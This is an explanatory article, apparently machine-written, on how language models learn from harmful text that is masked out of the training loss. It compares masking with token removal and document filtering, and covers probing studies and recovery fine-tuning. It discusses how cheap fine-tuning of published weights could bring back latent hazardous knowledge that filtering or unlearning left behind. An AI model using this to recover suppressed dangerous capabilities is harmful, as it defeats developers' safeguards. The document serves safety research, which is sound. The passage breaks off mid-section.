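# What language models learn from harmful text they see only as context, and how fast fine-tuning brings it out

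## Four ways to treat harmful text in training data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, then fine-tune it much more briefly on chosen examples, for instance to turn it into a chat assistant. The web contains plenty of abuse and some technical material that could help a person do serious harm, and a model that learns from such text can produce more of it. Developers usually remove this text before pretraining. A less drastic method keeps the text but switches off the part of training that teaches the model to write it. Researchers do not yet know how much of the harmful ability a model trained this way still picks up.

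### How a model learns from a token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the penalty for a poor guess: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next,

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

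The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, and zero if it gave it a probability of one. The first token of a document has nothing before it, so a start marker has to supply its context, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

A training step adds up the model's losses on a batch of documents and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the total. The step then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Pretraining repeats this many times. Each step makes whatever came next in the documents more probable, whether the text is good or bad.

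Each token has two roles in this process. In the sentence "Ana had a sprained ankle, so she took the lift", the word "ankle" is first a target, which the model has to predict from "Ana had a sprained", and then context, which helps the model predict "lift". Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call these the target role and the context role in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, and point out that a token's own loss reflects only the first. Whatever the model learns from using "ankle" as context shows up in the losses of later words.

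Tokens can affect what a model learns even when they serve only as context. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a model design from 2019, on nine billion tokens of web text after replacing about a tenth of the tokens with wrong ones. In one condition, the wrong tokens served only as context, and the model still had to predict the original token at each of those positions. Its predictions on clean text got worse. When a language model had picked the wrong tokens to fit the words before them, they did more damage as context than as targets. Setting the loss on the wrong tokens to zero left the model slightly worse than no intervention, perhaps partly because this also removed a tenth of its targets. However, the experiment used wrong words rather than dangerous knowledge, and it measured only how well models predict ordinary text.

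### The four treatments

In context-only exposure, the model receives a token as input during training but is never trained to predict it. This is one of several ways a developer can treat a passage that a classifier has flagged. Suppose the flagged span in the example sentence is "sprained ankle" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token.

| Treatment | What the model receives | What counts in the loss |
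|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training | Ana had a **sprained ankle**, so she took the lift. | Every word |
| Loss masking | Ana had a **sprained ankle**, so she took the lift. | Every word except "sprained" and "ankle" |
| Token removal | Ana had a ■ ■, so she took the lift. | Every word except the two hidden ones |
| Document filtering | Nothing: the whole page with this sentence is gone | Nothing |

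Unfiltered training is ordinary pretraining on everything, and a model that comes out of it is the unfiltered baseline against which researchers compare the others. Loss masking sets the loss of the flagged tokens to zero and leaves them in the input. If $m_i$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, the loss on a document becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - m_i)\,\ell_i .$$

Masking never trains the model to write "sprained ankle", but it does train the model to write "so she took the lift" after reading about the ankle, and this can change how the model processes the masked words. Token removal uses the same loss but also replaces each flagged token in the input with a special hidden token, so the model predicts the later words without seeing the flagged ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares masking and removal with document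 filtering, which drops every document that a classifier judges harmful.

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tested masking on harmless text in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on company emails, after inserting a nonsense three-word phrase into 100 of the emails and adding a watermark notice at the end of each of those. When writing freely, a normally trained model produced the phrase in 6 of 100 samples, and a model trained with the phrase masked never did. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the masked model added the notice 89% of the time, against 75% for the normal one. So the masked model had learned what should follow the phrase without learning to write it, although a hundred samples from one small model can't rule out that it would write the phrase once in a thousand tries.

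All the treatments except unfiltered training depend on labels, and labels are imperfect. The forget domain is the subject a developer wants the model not to master, and the retain domain is the subjects it should keep. If the classifier misses a forget-domain token, that token counts in the loss like any other, so a "masked" model has usually had some ordinary training on the forget domain. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the reference labels also contained errors. Labeling is difficult partly because the right label depends on context. "Virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and every word in "insert the catheter" is medical, including the words that are harmless elsewhere.

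Labelling whole documents avoids some of these fine-grained decisions but wastes good text, since a flagged passage often sits in an otherwise acceptable page. It can also miss many short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that the original GPT-2, trained on English pages with occasional scraps of French, learned enough French for researchers to elicit it with the right prompt. A document filter has to discard many good pages to catch such scraps.

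### Why keep harmful text as context

Developers who fine-tune a chat assistant commonly mask the user's messages, setting the loss on them to zero so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as standard technique. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training text contained an invented marker, and masking it let the model respond to the marker without learning to write it. After further fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with the mask behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical model trained without it, for reasons that remain unclear.

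The first advantage of masking harmful text is that it keeps sentences whole. After token removal, the model has to predict "so she took the lift" from a sentence with words missing, and a long run of hidden tokens can leave the remaining text making little sense. Rathi and Radford point out a drawback of masking. Because the flagged words stay in view, the model may form "non-trivial contextual representations" of them, which a developer may want to prevent.

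Other researchers want models to have those representations. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) observe that a model with no experience of toxic text handles it badly, which matters if it has to moderate a forum or answer an abusive user sensibly. They propose masking, and also tried a loss that penalises harmful tokens. They argue that the model has to make some sense of an insult to predict the harmless words that follow it. They applied the mask broadly, to every sentence in their added Reddit text that an automatic toxicity classifier scored above 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

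Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, extended the argument to dangerous knowledge by training models to give hazardous biology answers after a special marker and to refuse the same questions without it. Ordinary refusal training led a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse 97 of 166 questions from a standard virology test, most of which a safe model should answer. Their method reduced the refusals to 33. Across 24 runs, refusals also tended to be more selective in the models that had kept more of the hazardous knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.54). But these models learned to write the hazardous answers, so the result supports exposure in general and provides little evidence about masking.

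Rathi and Radford doubt that exposure is necessary when the aim is to remove a whole subject. A model that has never learned medicine can still detect that medical words are unfamiliar, which may be enough for it to refuse. Toxic text is harder to detect this way because most of its words also appear in harmless text. The case for masking is therefore stronger for toxic style than for technical knowledge.

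### Missing, or present and disconnected

Suppose a developer masks all medical text, and the finished model gives a nonsensical answer when asked how to treat a sprained ankle. The model may have learned nothing useful about sprains. Or it may have learned a fair amount, because the fact that an injured ankle hurts on the stairs helped it predict that someone would take the lift, but never have been trained to put this into medical words. In that case it has a latent capability, which is knowledge or skill held in the weights that the model does not show when prompted but that a little further training brings out. The model may also have learned only some of what it needs to answer.

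The two kinds of model can look the same from the outside. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model and keep training it on their own machines, and the developer cannot block requests or withdraw access. If the knowledge is missing, an attacker has to collect suitable text and pay for enough training to teach the subject, which a determined group may still do. If the knowledge is latent, a short, cheap round of fine-tuning could be enough to bring it out, in which case masking will have protected only against people who type questions. This worry has a precedent in machine unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. According to the studies that Rathi and Radford cite, a few steps of hostile fine-tuning bring the capability back.

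A company that keeps the weights on its own servers is in a better position because it can screen inputs and outputs, although attackers get past such screens too. Lee and colleagues' method deliberately leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights. They claim it is safe only in this setting and say that a published model would need other defences as well.

Context-only exposure happens during training and changes the model's weights. "Context" can also mean the text in a conversation, where a user can paste harmful text into a prompt or let the model fetch it with a search tool. The model can then use that text in the conversation without any change to its weights. A model could be safe in one respect and unsafe in the other. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose result Rathi and Radford report, found that document filtering does not protect against an attacker who supplies the missing information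 in the prompt. That result does not show what a model learns from masked training.

### Looking inside, and training further

Researchers have two main tools for telling missing knowledge from latent knowledge. The first is the linear probe, a simple classifier that is little more than a weighted sum with a cut-off. Researchers train it on a model's internal activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token, to test whether they encode some property. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the model's last layer to separate toxic online comments from harmless ones, with 8,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to separate medical tokens from other tokens. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the distinction, but not that the model uses it when it writes. A model may also detect that a sentence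 is about medicine without knowing any medicine.

The second instrument, recovery fine-tuning, is closer to what an attacker would do. Researchers train the finished model further on forget-domain text and watch how quickly its loss on such text falls. The parity point is the amount of recovery fine-tuning at which the model matches the unfiltered baseline. Rathi and Radford used articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and gave each model the learning rate (the size of each training step) that got it to parity in the fewest steps, as a competent attacker would. Any model will learn medicine from enough medical text, so the parity point means little on its own. It needs to be compared with the parity point of a model trained with token removal, which had the same documents with the flagged words hidden. If the masked model reaches parity much sooner, the most likely reason is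 that it learned something from seeing those words.

These experiments use medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford say they could not afford models large enough to give a measurable signal on truly dangerous capabilities. Their largest had 1.8 billion parameters, and they trained on a selection of educational web pages because models of that size did poorly on the relevant tests after training on ordinary web text. Models this small can learn enough medicine to measure with public exams, and researchers can study it without handling weapons material. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which a developer would want to keep, much as dangerous virology is closely related to the virology behind vaccines. But medical facts are spread over many ordinary pages, whereas a dangerous procedure may depend on a few rare details, so a model could recover medical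 knowledge quickly and a dangerous procedure slowly.

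## Which parts of a model harmful context can change

How fast a masked model recovers depends on how the masked text changed its weights during pretraining. A training step changes a weight only if that weight affected the loss on some unmasked token, so we can work out much of the masked text's effect from the loss itself.

### The selective loss

Wang and colleagues call their method Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. A classifier gives each token $x_i$ of a document $X$ a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. Training then minimises

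$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big( (1 - l_i)\, \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + l_i\, f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \Big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before token $i$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to a token. Because $l_i$ is 0 or 1, only one of the two terms applies to each token. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, and high-risk tokens get a function $f_\theta$ that the developer chooses.

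The masked form sets $f_\theta = 0$, which gives the formula for loss masking. The unlikelihood form sets $f_\theta = \log(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, so the loss grows as the model assigns more probability to a high-risk token.

### Five tokens, two of them masked

The sentence "Ana's sprained ankle hurts" could be split into five tokens: "Ana", "'s", "sprained", "ankle" and "hurts". The classifier might flag tokens 3 and 4, "sprained" and "ankle", and the developer might then mask them.

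Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, the model computes a query for each position and compares it with the keys of that position and every earlier one. It then takes a weighted average of those positions' values, with more weight where query and key match well. The feed-forward part transforms the numbers at each position separately. The last layer's output at position $t$ is the hidden state $h_t$, which the model uses to predict token $t+1$.

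| Position | Token the model receives | Token it has to predict | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 's | Yes |
| 2 | 's | sprained | No |
| 3 | sprained | ankle | No |
| 4 | ankle | hurts | Yes |

The mask removes the loss on the predictions at positions 2 and 3, one place to the left of the masked words. At position 4 the model has just received the masked word "ankle", and its prediction of "hurts" counts fully toward the loss.

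To find the gradient of the loss on "hurts", which we can call $\ell_5$, the training software works backwards through everything that went into $h_4$. That includes the embedding of "ankle" and all the queries and feed-forward computations at position 4. It also includes whatever position 4 took from position 3. With a single attention head, the attention output at position 4 is

$$o_4 = \sum_{s=1}^{4} \alpha_{4s} v_s, \qquad \alpha_{4s} = \frac{e^{q_4 \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{4} e^{q_4 \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}},$$

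where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and $\alpha_{4s}$ is the weight that position 4 gives to position $s$. The gradient that reaches the value of "sprained" is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell_5}{\partial v_3} = \alpha_{43}\, \frac{\partial \ell_5}{\partial o_4}.$$

If position 4 gives "sprained" a weight of 0.4, the value of "sprained" receives 0.4 times the gradient on the attention output. If the weight is close to zero, the value receives almost no gradient. The gradient also reaches the key of "sprained" through $\alpha_{43}$, so training can increase or decrease the model's attention to the word. From the key and the value, the gradient continues through the lower layers at position 3, including their feed-forward parts, to the embedding of "sprained".

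The final hidden state at position 3, $h_3$, gets no gradient, because it is used only to predict "ankle" and the mask has removed that loss. The last layer still changes because of the other positions, which share its weights. But no gradient corrects what the model would write after "sprained".

### Why masking never raises a masked word

The model predicts by giving every word $w$ in its vocabulary a score $z_w$ and turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

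$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

If $y$ is the word that came next, the loss is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_w} = \begin{cases} p_w - 1 & \text{if } w = y,\\ p_w & \text{for every other word.} \end{cases}$$

Training moves the scores against the gradient. It raises the target's score in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other score in proportion to that word's own probability. Suppose that the vocabulary has only four words and that the model is at position 4, about to predict "hurts". With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, one step does this:

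| Word | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurts (target) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.67 |
| is | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| ankle | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.11 |
| sprained | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 |

The mask multiplies the whole gradient by zero at positions 2 and 3, so training there makes "ankle" neither more nor less likely after "sprained". Only positions where another word is the target affect "ankle", and the gradient on it there is always positive. Training therefore only pushes down a word that is masked at every occurrence. The push weakens as the word becomes less likely (at a probability of 0.0001, the gradient is 0.0001), so the word becomes rare and stays rare.

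This is exact for the direct gradient on a word's score but only approximate for a trained model. A word's score is the product of its output vector and the hidden state, $z_w = u_w \cdot h$. A training step that raises the score of "hurts" also shifts the hidden state, which can raise the scores of other words with similar output vectors. Some models, including the SmolLM2 models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, use one vector per word for both input and output. In these models, learning to use "ankle" as context also changes the vector that scores "ankle" as a prediction, and the mask doesn't control the direction of that change.

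The argument also holds only if the word is masked everywhere. That is plausible for the name of a rare drug but not for most words in an insult, because nearly every word in a toxic comment is a normal target in other documents. Masking toxic text therefore keeps the model from being trained to combine the words in that way, but it still learns to produce the words themselves.

### What the model can learn from masked text

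Masked text can teach a model only what helps it predict the unmasked text that follows. If "she took the lift" follows both a sprain and a fracture, telling the injuries apart doesn't help the model reduce its loss. It does help if the article goes on to describe one patient back at work after two weeks and the other after ten. A model trained this way on a patient's diary could learn a lot about what an illness is like and very little about doses.

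Canaries, which are training examples with a planted secret, give some evidence on how far context shapes what a model stores. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models to rewrite emails. Each canary's reply contained a four-digit code and counted in the loss. The user's message did not count in the loss, and the researchers varied whether it included the code. When it did, the models learned to copy the code and could hardly recall it without seeing it in the message, even after many repetitions. When the message left the code out, the models had to predict it from the rest of the email, and recall could become reliable.

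If a harmful passage is masked but stays in context, the model can use it to predict details that a later unmasked sentence repeats, so training does less to make the model store them. If token removal hides the passage, the model may memorise those details instead. But the codes were arbitrary digits and the models were already pretrained, so the effect could be much weaker for ordinary text in pretraining.

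Models can also learn details of their context that have no obvious bearing on the task. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, compute no loss on the images. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers wrote a person's "favorite number" on training images for a recognition task unrelated to numbers. The trained model's loss on that task depended on whether a test image showed the right person's number or someone else's. Presumably the model had learned to use the number as a cue to the answer, because each number went with one person.

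*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the gradient argument. The researchers fine-tuned models on German hospital records, among other data, with personal names in the inputs but not in the training targets. Given the 50 tokens before a name and its first letter, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model completed 91 names after fine-tuning, up from 25 before, although both totals cover only 15 different people. An 8-billion-parameter model completed fewer names after fine-tuning, down from 83 to 48. If the training code computed no loss on the inputs, then masked words can become easier for a model to write, perhaps through the shared vectors and shifting hidden states described above. If it did compute that loss, the names were ordinary targets and the result has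 no bearing on masking. Consistent with the gradient argument, the model memorised names in document headers, which were useless for the task, only at a learning rate about ten times higher, even though they were among the most frequent names.

**Fully masked documents.** If every $l_i$ in a document is 1, every term of the masked loss is zero, and so is the gradient. The model learns nothing from the document, just as if a filter had dropped it. It also learns nothing from a masked passage at the end of a document, since no unmasked word follows it.

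This means the other test by Kosireddy and Lucas couldn't have shown much about what a model learns from reading. They put an invented 59-token signature at the end of 100 emails. Given the sign-off and the name, the normally trained model reproduced the signature every time and the masked model never did, which shows that masking stops a model from learning to recite. But little or nothing came after the signature, so the masked model had hardly any occasion to use it as context. Their trigger phrase was in the middle of the emails, with text to predict after it, and the masked model did learn what should follow that phrase.

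How much a model learns from masked harmful text depends on how that text is mixed with harmless text. Of the roughly 212 million Reddit tokens that Wang and colleagues added, 97 million scored as harmless and counted in the loss. They masked the other 115 million, so the toxic sentences had plenty of unmasked text around them. A laboratory protocol that a classifier flags entirely contributes nothing to the loss, whereas a magazine article with a flagged term in every paragraph gives the model many chances to learn what follows those terms. So with masking, a model might learn more about a dangerous subject from popular writing than from a technical manual.

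**Tokens the classifier misses.** Suppose the classifier flags "sprained" but misses "ankle". The loss at position 3 then counts, so training makes the model more likely to predict "ankle" after "sprained". Under token removal, the same mistake makes the model more likely to predict "ankle" after a hidden token, which is a much vaguer association. Each miss tends to teach a masked model more, because the model sees the harmful words that come before the missed one.

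The pattern of misses also matters. *Surprise Masking* (2026) compared ways of choosing which tokens to mask in code that contained private information. Two methods can mask the same share of sensitive tokens but differ in how easily an attacker can extract a private value, if one of them leaves every occurrence of that value exposed. If a classifier always misses one slang name for a drug, the model would learn that name as thoroughly as it would from unfiltered training, even if the classifier catches nearly everything else.

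### Damage as a target and damage as context

In their experiment with wrong words, Yuan and colleagues trained four versions of GPT-2-large: one on clean text only, one with wrong tokens only as targets, one with them only as context, and one with them as both. Damage here means the rise in a model's loss on clean text it had not trained on.

There were two kinds of wrong token. Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary. Predictable replacements were words that a small language model ranked 10th to 50th most likely to follow the preceding text, so that they were fluent but wrong. A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original words, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

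When the wrong tokens served as both context and targets, predictable and random tokens did about the same damage. As targets alone, the random tokens did more, as their high loss would suggest. As context alone, the predictable tokens did more. Across 19,531 held-out stretches of text, the model with errors in its context did worse than the model with errors in its targets on 95.1% of the stretches when the replacements were predictable, but better on 99.6% when they were random. The same reversal appeared in two other model families and in every repeated run, though it was smaller when the researchers replaced 3% of the tokens instead of 10%.

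A further experiment suggests why. The researchers chose replacement words by how well they fitted the words before them and, separately, the words after them. Replacements that fitted the preceding words better always did less damage as targets. As context, they did slightly less damage if they also fitted the following words, and more damage if they did not. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to ignore obvious nonsense in its input but relies on a wrong word that fits the words before it, which then misleads the model about what comes next.

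Yuan and colleagues then told the training code exactly where the predictable replacements were and tried two remedies. One was loss masking at those positions. They scored each remedy by the share of the damage that it undid,

$$\frac{V_{\text{noise}} - V_{\text{remedy}}}{V_{\text{noise}} - V_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $V$ is the loss on clean held-out text after training with uncorrected errors, with the remedy, or on clean data. Masking scored −13% on GPT-2 and −0.3% on SmolLM2, so it undid none of the damage. It stopped the models from learning to write the wrong words, but the larger part of the harm came from reading them, and the later predictions still did that. Nor did it supply the correct word as a target in place of the wrong one.

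The other remedy was a reliability flag. It kept every token and every loss term, but added a learned vector to the input representation of each wrong token so that all later predictions could use the flag. This undid 39% of the damage on GPT-2 and 41% on SmolLM2. The same flag at random positions undid none of it (−1%), so the benefit came from identifying which tokens were wrong.

A loss mask doesn't affect what a model learns from using a token as context, and this also applies to harmful text. The numbers probably don't carry over, because a replaced word has no connection with the sentence after it, whereas the reply to an insult or the next line of a medical article follows naturally from what came before. In the researchers' own comparison, fluent text with a fitting continuation made good context. Harmful text should therefore help a model to predict, whereas the replaced words misled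 it. Wang and colleagues hope the model will learn from harmful context in this way, while Rathi and Radford want to avoid it.

The flag can't replace a mask here, because it leaves the loss in place and the model learns to write the flagged text. The same is true of the special marker used by Lee and colleagues. A developer could both mask and flag a passage, so that the model reads it as harmful but isn't trained to write it, but Yuan and colleagues report no such run.

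### Facts that no sentence states

A model can also learn things that aren't explicit in any of its training documents. Rathi and Radford cite work on this by Berglund and colleagues (2023) and Treutlein and colleagues (2024) as a reason to expect that a model will form representations of masked tokens.

The gradient argument shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier flags the name of a sleeping pill wherever it appears, along with every sentence that explains what the pill does. The unmasked text around the name still describes one person who dozed off on the bus after taking it, another who slept through her alarm, and a third who should not have been driving. Representing the pill as something that makes people sleepy lowers the loss on all these sentences, so training favours that representation even though the sentence "this is a sedative" never counted toward the loss. The model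 might then answer a question about the pill in ordinary words without further training.

This kind of inference needs many documents and a fact with visible effects in harmless text. A drug's effects on people fit that description, but the temperature of a reaction or the order of steps in a synthesis mostly doesn't, because the rest of an article reads the same whatever they are. If this is right, a model trained with masking would learn the general properties of a dangerous substance more readily than the instructions for making it.

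### What to expect from probes and recovery fine-tuning

These arguments give different expectations for the four treatments. The table assumes that the flagged words are technical terms that seldom appear elsewhere.

| Treatment | What the flagged words teach | What a linear probe should find | Recovery fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training | Reading and writing them | The subject and fine distinctions within it | None needed |
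| Loss masking | Reading them, as far as later harmless text depends on it | The subject, and some fine distinctions | Faster than after token removal |
| Token removal | Neither | The subject, mostly as unfamiliar words | Slowest |
| Document filtering | Neither in dropped documents, both in passages the filter missed | Depends on how much the filter missed | Depends on how much the filter missed |

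Recovery fine-tuning makes the masked words into targets, in most cases for the first time. Their low probability doesn't prevent the model from learning them. When a target's probability $p$ is near zero, the loss gradient on its score is $p - 1$, or almost −1, which is the strongest upward push that softmax allows. A masked model therefore has to learn the last step, from a hidden state to the right technical word, and its embeddings and middle layers already carry some information about what the words mean. After token removal, the model has to learn that information too. Masked models should therefore recover sooner, and Rathi and Radford found that they do. We can't predict the size of the gap from this argument alone, because it depends on how much the harmless text revealed.

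It also leaves open whether masking works better than document filtering. A document filter removes the harmless text around a flagged passage as well as the passage itself, so the model can't learn from the passage even as context. But if the filter misses a short passage, the model trains on it as both target and context. If the filter is poor enough, a masked model could end up with less harmful knowledge than a filtered one.

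Fine-tuning should bring out toxic style quickly after any of the four treatments, with a smaller gap between masking and removal than for medicine. Even a model that never read a toxic comment has learned most of the words and grammar elsewhere, so fine-tuning only has to make a certain way of combining them more likely.

A probe's result can depend on which layer it reads. The final hidden state at a masked word is trained only if the next word is unmasked, while the middle layers receive gradients from all the later predictions that attend to the word. A probe on the last layer could therefore miss information that a masked model holds in earlier layers. After token removal, the input embedding of a word that is always hidden stays close to its random starting value, at least in a model with separate input and output vectors. A probe may separate such words from ordinary ones because their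 embeddings look untrained, and it would then identify medical words even in a model that can't tell neurology from infectious disease.

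## Probing: what masked models represent

A linear probe gives each piece of text a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the model's activations and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples. If higher scores indicate toxic comments, researchers usually evaluate the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three toxic comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the toxic comment scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

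### Toxic comments

Wang and colleagues worked with OLMo 1B, a model of about a billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Pretraining from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a late version of OLMo and repeated its last 1,020 training steps, about four billion tokens, with the original settings. Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, had already been filtered for toxicity, so the starting model had been trained on little toxic text. The researchers replaced randomly selected documents in those steps with Reddit documents from March to December 2023 that had failed the same filter. The Reddit text made up about 5% of the total.

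The toxicity classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into three bands, and each version of the model treated the bands differently:

| Model | Harmless sentences (score below 0.0001, 97M tokens) | Middle band (81M tokens) | Clearly toxic sentences (score above 0.99, 34M tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (the original OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
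| Unfiltered baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked | Ordinary loss | Context only | Context only |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalised |

The unlikelihood model was trained on the middle band in the ordinary way because penalising it had slightly degraded performance. Much of that band is normal speech, and penalising normal speech distorts what the model writes, whereas masking it only removes some training targets.

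They trained each new version three times, each with a new data order and a new selection of Reddit documents. For every model, they then fitted three probes to last-layer activations, each using a different sample of equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from CivilComments, a public collection of online comments. The reported AUROC is the average over the three probes.

The control had the lowest AUROC, and training on the harmless Reddit sentences did not raise it. The unfiltered baseline scored higher, and the masked and unlikelihood models scored higher still. Wang and colleagues plot the scores with 95% confidence intervals but describe only their order in the text.

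The most useful comparison is between the masked model and the low-risk baseline. Both learned to predict the same harmless Reddit sentences, and neither learned to predict sentences the classifier had flagged, but only the masked model had the flagged sentences in its context. Its higher AUROC is therefore direct evidence that context-only exposure builds a representation of toxicity, at least in a model of this size.

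The masked model and the low-risk baseline, both trained on Reddit, learned ordinary Reddit writing about equally well, but only the masked model became better at recognising abuse. On harmless Reddit text that none of the models had seen, the masked model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 17.14 and the low-risk baseline's was 17.19, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The control's was 18.78. This suggests that the masked model's improvement at recognising abuse did not come from being better at Reddit text in general.

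In a smaller experiment with one billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens (2% to 32% of the total). AUROC rose consistently with the amount of toxic text, both for masked models and for models trained normally on the same text. The researchers ran each setting only once, but a steady rise is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference.

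They also fine-tuned the models from the main experiment on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Every model's AUROC went up, including the control's, so some sensitivity to toxicity comes from ordinary chat training. The masked and unlikelihood models still best combined a high AUROC with low toxicity in the text they generated.

All this exposure came at the very end of pretraining. Wang and colleagues expect a larger effect if a model reads masked toxic text throughout pretraining, and they call their gains a lower bound. That is a reasonable guess, but they leave testing it to future work.

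It's odd that the masked model did better on the probe than the unfiltered baseline, since the baseline had read the same sentences and also learned to write them. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. The unlikelihood model's result has a natural explanation. To lower the probability of toxic words, the model has to detect where one is likely to come next, and it needs that information in its last layer, which is the layer the probe uses.

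The choice of layer may matter differently for the masked model, because the last layers of a transformer mostly prepare the prediction of the next token. Ordinary training on toxic text teaches the model to use its final hidden state in the middle of an insult to predict the insult's next word. Masking removes that training signal, so the final state may keep more of what the lower layers computed about the whole comment. If so, the unfiltered baseline might match or beat the masked model when researchers probe a middle layer. They could test this with little compute by probing every layer. Until someone does, the result shows that masked models encode toxicity well, but not that they encode it better than normally trained models.

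### Ordinary training on toxic text

A related experiment isolates the effect of toxic data without masking. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained OLMo-1B models on C4, a web corpus filtered to remove most toxic text, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

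The model has 16 attention heads in each of its 24 layers, and Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the 384 heads. Each probe used its head's activations at the last token of 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had labelled as toxic or not. They fitted the probes on four-fifths of the statements and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points.

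Average accuracy rose by only about one point, but the average includes every head, and most heads probably have little to do with toxicity. The more noticeable change was that the model trained on 4chan had more heads with high accuracy. In a second test, the researchers fitted probes to comments from another data set, took the probe from the layer where it was most accurate, and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. About 6 of the 50 were toxic words in the C4 model and about 11 in the 4chan model.

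Li and colleagues explain these gains with the idea of superposition. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so it has to store many of them in overlapping directions. They define the entanglement of a feature $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Li and colleagues then trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences with twelve features to store in four dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because even a perfectly even arrangement would have an entanglement of 0.43, but the common features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data had a higher entanglement, which fell towards 0.8 as the researchers added more examples of them. They infer that a model trained on clean text may store toxicity along almost the same direction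 as some unrelated but more common concept.

In this experiment, each piece of 4chan text was both target and context, so the result alone doesn't show which role caused the gain. Li and colleagues also didn't include a baseline of harmless forum posts, and the 4chan model had read more text in total, so some of the gain could come from informal language or extra data. Wang and colleagues addressed both problems by keeping the total amount of text constant and including a low-risk baseline, which showed that harmless forum text did not help. Together, the two experiments suggest that toxic text improves a model's representation of toxicity, even when the model only reads it as context.

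It would be useful to repeat the nearest-token test on a masked model, listing the tokens whose output vectors are closest to its toxicity direction. That direction reflects what the model has learned to recognise, while the output vectors of toxic words reflect what it can readily write. A masked model could have a clear toxicity direction with few toxic words near it. If toxic words did cluster there, recognising and writing toxic text would rely on more of the same representations than is assumed in the case for masking, and fine-tuning would have less to change.

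### Medical words

Rathi and Radford probed models that had been kept from learning a whole subject, medicine, rather than a style of speech. They trained a probe on the model's layers in turn to classify each token as medical or non-medical, using 2.05 million labelled tokens, mostly from academic papers. For comparison, they included the classifier that had flagged the medical tokens before pretraining, which was trained on four times as many tokens.

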